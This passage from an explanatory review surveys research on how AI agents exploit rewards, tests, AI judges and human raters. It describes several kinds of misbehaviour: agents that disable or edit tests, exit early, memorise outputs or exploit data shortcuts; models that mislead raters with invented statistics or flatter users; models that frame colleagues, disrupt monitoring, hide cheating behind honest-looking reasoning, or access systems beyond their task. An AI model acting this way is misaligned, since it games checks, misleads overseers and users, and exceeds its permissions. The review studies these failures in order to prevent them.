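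Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than updated reward models to keep up with more capable agents, because the critic improves along with the agent. They did not compare the two methods experimentally, and their critic needed a word limit to keep it from exploiting the judge.

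## Whether tests and human raters are harder to exploit

Kenton and colleagues trained an agent that persuaded an AI judge by writing in an authoritative tone and making up comments from a critic. Tone has no effect on a unit test, which runs the agent's program and compares its output with the correct output. People can fall for rhetoric too, but they know what they want and can object to behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. Tests and human raters therefore look harder to exploit than an AI judge, and researchers have tested whether they are.

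### Passing a test without solving the problem

In many coding tasks, the agent's program runs alongside the test that checks it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes two ways a program can exploit this to pass without solving the problem. It can exit with a success signal before the first check runs, or it can recognise the test's inputs and return the expected outputs.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns such tricks, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their models learned of the tricks from a prompt or from synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, and were then trained on coding tasks where the tricks worked. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They report that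 Anthropic's models went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations, a spread that researchers call emergent misalignment. These evaluations included tests of whether a model would frame a colleague or disrupt a monitoring system.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the tricks and told the model not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most runs. When the description of the tricks came only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, two of the four did.

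The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One of the worst models misbehaved 12.8% of the time, averaged over six evaluations, but most of that came from one evaluation, in which it framed a colleague in 65% of trials. It averaged about 2.4% on the other five. The largest model showed almost no increase in misbehaviour when the prompt described the tricks. In two models, the documents alone increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, so learning to cheat can't explain all of it. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this early increase.

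If the misbehaviour spreads because a model learns that it is doing something wrong, documents that present the tricks as acceptable might prevent it. *Shallow Beliefs* tested this by training on about 56,000 such documents, then on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model's written reasoning worked towards an honest solution, but the model then used a trick, so anyone who checked only the reasoning would have missed the cheating. This happened more often when training strongly penalized the model for moving away from its starting version.

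### Shortcuts in the data

A test program can work as intended and still reward the wrong behaviour. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in the data instead of the code. Agents received a table of training examples and a public test set, and had to write a program that made predictions. A fixed evaluator scored each version on the public test set, and the agent could keep improving its program until time ran out. The researchers then scored the final program on a hidden test set where the shortcut did not work.

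In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a device, and the number to predict is

y = signal in the features + the entity's own offset + noise

Suppose a row's features suggest a reading of 20, but the device always reads 5 too high. A program that relies on the features predicts 20, while one that looks up the device in the training data finds readings near 25 and predicts 25. The lookup improves predictions on the public test set, which contains the same devices as the training data, but gives no advantage on the hidden test set, where every device is new.

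In the second task, the training data contains near-copies of the public test rows, with the same answers. In the third, the labels are random, so no program can reliably score above 50% without cheating, and the right response is to report that there is nothing to learn.

Seven agents each faced 180 combinations of data and instructions. Half of the runs included a rule that warned against such shortcuts. Two language models then judged whether the submitted program amounted to reward hacking:

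| Runs | Share judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|
| All | 57.1% |
| Repeated entities | 82.5% |
| Near-copies | 72.5% |
| Coin flips | 16.3% |
| Without the rule | 60.2% |
| With the rule | 54.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%, partly because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. The rule lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to assess each experiment's validity as they logged it made no difference either.

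In six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges flagged contained some sign that the agent recognised what it was doing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned its method in about a third of its flagged runs and submitted the result anyway.

Some of these runs may not be cheating. The instructions gave the lowest possible error as the goal, and averaging a device's past readings is sensible if the same devices will appear again. The judges also didn't require intent to cheat. But an agent that was explicitly warned has less of an excuse, and the rate in those runs was only six percentage points lower. None of the agents was trained on these tasks, so the results show how existing agents pursue a score, not how prolonged training on a flawed score would change them.

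An agent can also look beyond its task for information about how it is scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

### What a stronger test requires

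Ordinary tests leave many gaps. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which 7.8% of all solutions on a popular programming benchmark counted as correct but failed the developers' own test suite, and another in which agents bypassed the checking program in 10.2% of attempts.

Their own benchmark, in which agents repair broken online services, shows how much work a stronger check takes. After the agent finishes, a program runs a set of checks that the agent can't see. It sends new traffic to the service for three minutes and measures the service's speed and error rate. It also restarts the service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, and checks that the agent has stayed within its permissions and left protected data intact.

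Fu and colleagues also tested the checks by requiring that a known correct repair pass and that an agent that did nothing fail. The second requirement would have exposed the flaw that let a do-nothing agent pass many of τ-bench's airline tasks. Other agents then searched for ways to cheat, and the researchers fixed the gaps the search revealed.

This effort produced 20 tasks, far fewer than most training runs need. The benchmark also measures finished agents, so it doesn't show whether an agent could find a way to exploit the checks given thousands of attempts during training.

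### Wrong answers that convince people

A human rater could reject a program that exits before the test begins, but subtler errors are harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such errors even harder to catch.

In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests.

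The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One reward model had learned from human evaluations of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers to their own prompts. Raters assessed answers from before and after training without knowing which were which:

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
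|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. In the first column, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. They did not become careless, since on the programming task they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests after the models were trained.

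The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, using invented statistics or selected quotations and contradicting themselves less often. Their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the students couldn't easily read them and had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed.

No rater took part in the training. For programming, the researchers had observed that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward agreed with human ratings almost as well as people agreed with each other. In effect, the model learned to game a weak test, and people were vulnerable because they checked programs in much the same way.

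Wen and colleagues also trained the models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came from the gap between the reward and the truth, not from reinforcement learning itself. Time probably matters too. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had produced the correct answers to the reading questions, so the questions were not beyond human ability.

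### When users reward agreement

People can also prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one. OpenAI learned this from an update it released on 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

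The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The company published no experiment that separated the causes.

The episode also shows that human judgments can conflict. Users in a small trial liked the new model, and OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The experts had noticed a problem that the users' ratings and the automatic tests missed.

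Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit. In the standard idealised account, training changes the probability of an answer y from its original value to

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y))

where r is the reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards it. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 20% of the model's answers endorse it. If every agreeing answer earns 1 and every correction earns 0, the share of agreeing answers rises to 40% when β is 1 and 65% when β is 2. If corrections earn the extra point instead, the share falls to 8% when β is 1. A model that never endorsed the belief would have nothing for training to amplify.

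For each of many questions where the user suggested something false, Shapira and colleagues collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

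This doesn't mean that people generally want flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and distinguished appropriate agreement from agreement with claims that called for correction. The share of comparisons where people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share where they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in the first collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

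The collections differed more when the user was wrong. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena's users do. ChatGPT's users also rate replies to their own messages. The comparison fits this idea but doesn't prove it, because the two collections also differ in their annotators and instructions.

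A model trained with an AI judge instead of human raters can still learn to agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose rubrics emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than with rubrics that suppressed the same values. The researchers had selected values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

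### What the agent can exploit in each source

The weaknesses of programs, models and people call for different remedies:

| Source | What the agent can exploit | What reduces the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Whatever it fails to check, and the program itself if the agent can change it | Broader or hidden checks, and no write access for the agent |
| Judge model | Its preferences for certain styles and its trust in the agent's account | A more accurate judge, a critic or direct access to evidence |
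| Person | Limited time and knowledge, and a liking for agreement | More time, expertise and help with checking |

A trick that exploits an automated test usually works every time, so an agent can learn it quickly and use it everywhere. Tricks should work less reliably on human raters because raters differ from one another, but raters may share a weakness, such as a preference for agreement. Tests are also easier to fix. A developer who discovers that an agent can pass a test by making it exit early can block that trick permanently, but raters will always have limited time and knowledge.

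Exploitation can be harder to detect with human raters than with tests. A program that returns memorised outputs looks suspicious to anyone who reads it, whereas a misleading argument succeeds because it looks sound. Wen and colleagues point out that such an argument can also fool developers who check a few answers.

A rater's explanation may not reveal the problem either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to report 91% of these swaps, and many justified a choice they had not made. The experiment doesn't measure exploitation, since an agent can't normally swap answers this way, but it shows that a plausible explanation is weak evidence of a careful judgment.

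AI judges had a different weakness in Wu's tests. The typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time when explicitly pressured to do so. Nine of the fifteen models almost always detected the error when a calm message misstated their choice.

None of these studies trained the same agent against a program, a judge and human raters on the same task, so their results can't show which is hardest to exploit overall. The answer probably depends on the task, since a program can check arithmetic more easily than tact.

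### Live and recorded feedback

An agent may also be able to influence what it learns from a source. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn what to aim for while already pursuing it. Its example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. A career in banking yields 10 points and one in medicine yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can guarantee 10 points by asking the mother, and so chooses the answer instead of learning it.

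The researchers call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the average reward function it expects to learn. They use a game of chess to show that preventing this is not enough. A coin toss determines which side the agent plays, and the agent is normally rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. A reward for white winning and a reward for black winning remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent would choose the reversal because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

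The stronger requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change. For example, if both parents would give the same advice, asking either one reveals that advice without influencing it.

Comparisons that people recorded before training meet this requirement in one sense, because the agent cannot alter them, but it can still exploit errors in them. Wen and colleagues used fixed rewards throughout training, and the resulting models still misled people. Recorded labels can also become outdated, as with the Pong agent that learned to prolong volleys without scoring.

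Live feedback lets people correct a new trick when it appears, but it also lets the agent influence their reactions. Armstrong and colleagues mainly analyse an agent that knows how feedback becomes reward and plans around it. They also ran experiments on a grid-world version of the career example with Q-learning, an ordinary reinforcement learning method that works by trial and error. A Q-learning agent could influence people without planning to, by repeating whatever earned good ratings. A program that scores the agent also responds during training, but its standard stays the same unless the agent can edit it.

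### Reward, imitation and other uses

How much an agent exploits feedback also depends on how training uses that feedback. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with arithmetic puzzles in which the agent must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. The agent writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test. Because the agent can edit both, it can also change the target or make the test accept any answer. The researchers checked the arithmetic separately, so they knew exactly how often each model cheated.

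The researchers first trained eight models with the test result as the main reward. Two learned to cheat, while the others improved at the puzzles. The researchers then had models imitate solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before giving them the same reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common precaution, but o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle, so about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples, or fewer than 200, contained cheating.

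After imitation alone, the models almost never cheated. Some cheated far more after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to cheat from reward alone, cheated on 96.3% of puzzles. It nearly always disabled the test, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat from reward alone changed the target. This suggests that Qwen2.5-7B learned its method from the examples. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data, still almost never cheated after reinforcement learning.

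After imitation training, a model makes an error about as often as the error appears in the examples, while reward training can multiply that rate. A developer who tested these models only after imitation training would have concluded that the contaminated examples were harmless.

An agent should have even less incentive to exploit feedback that it is trained to predict, as the odd-one-out agents were with their explanations. The prediction loss rewards the agent for anticipating the words, not for obtaining a favourable message. Wrong explanations could still mislead the agent, though Lampinen and colleagues tested only true ones.

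An agent that only imitates relabelled attempts has no direct incentive to fool the labeller. Wrong labels can still do harm, as they did when robots were trained with DIAL's loosest filter. The agent does have a direct incentive to fool the labelling model when that model also scores its attempts for reinforcement learning, as in Xu, Jiang and colleagues' method.

The training rule in self-distillation does not reward the agent for receiving milder criticism. But the agent can copy a teacher's faults, such as the overconfidence of a teacher that has already read the solution.

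The evidence for these claims varies in strength:

| Use of feedback | Incentive to exploit it | Harm from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Direct, and tested with programs, judges and stand-ins for human raters | Tested |
| Imitation of accepted attempts | Little cheating after imitation in one test, but reward later amplified it | Tested |
| Prediction target | Weaker, inferred from the training rule | Inferred from tests with true explanations |
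| New instruction | Weaker for imitation and direct if a model also gives rewards, both inferred | Tested |
| Teacher context | Weaker, inferred from the training rule | Tested, with results that depend on the error |

Feedback can also favour bad behaviour even when it isn't used in training. OpenAI used its trial with users to decide whether to release the new GPT-4o. A company that repeatedly releases whichever version users like best selects for models that please them, even if it never uses their ratings as a reward.
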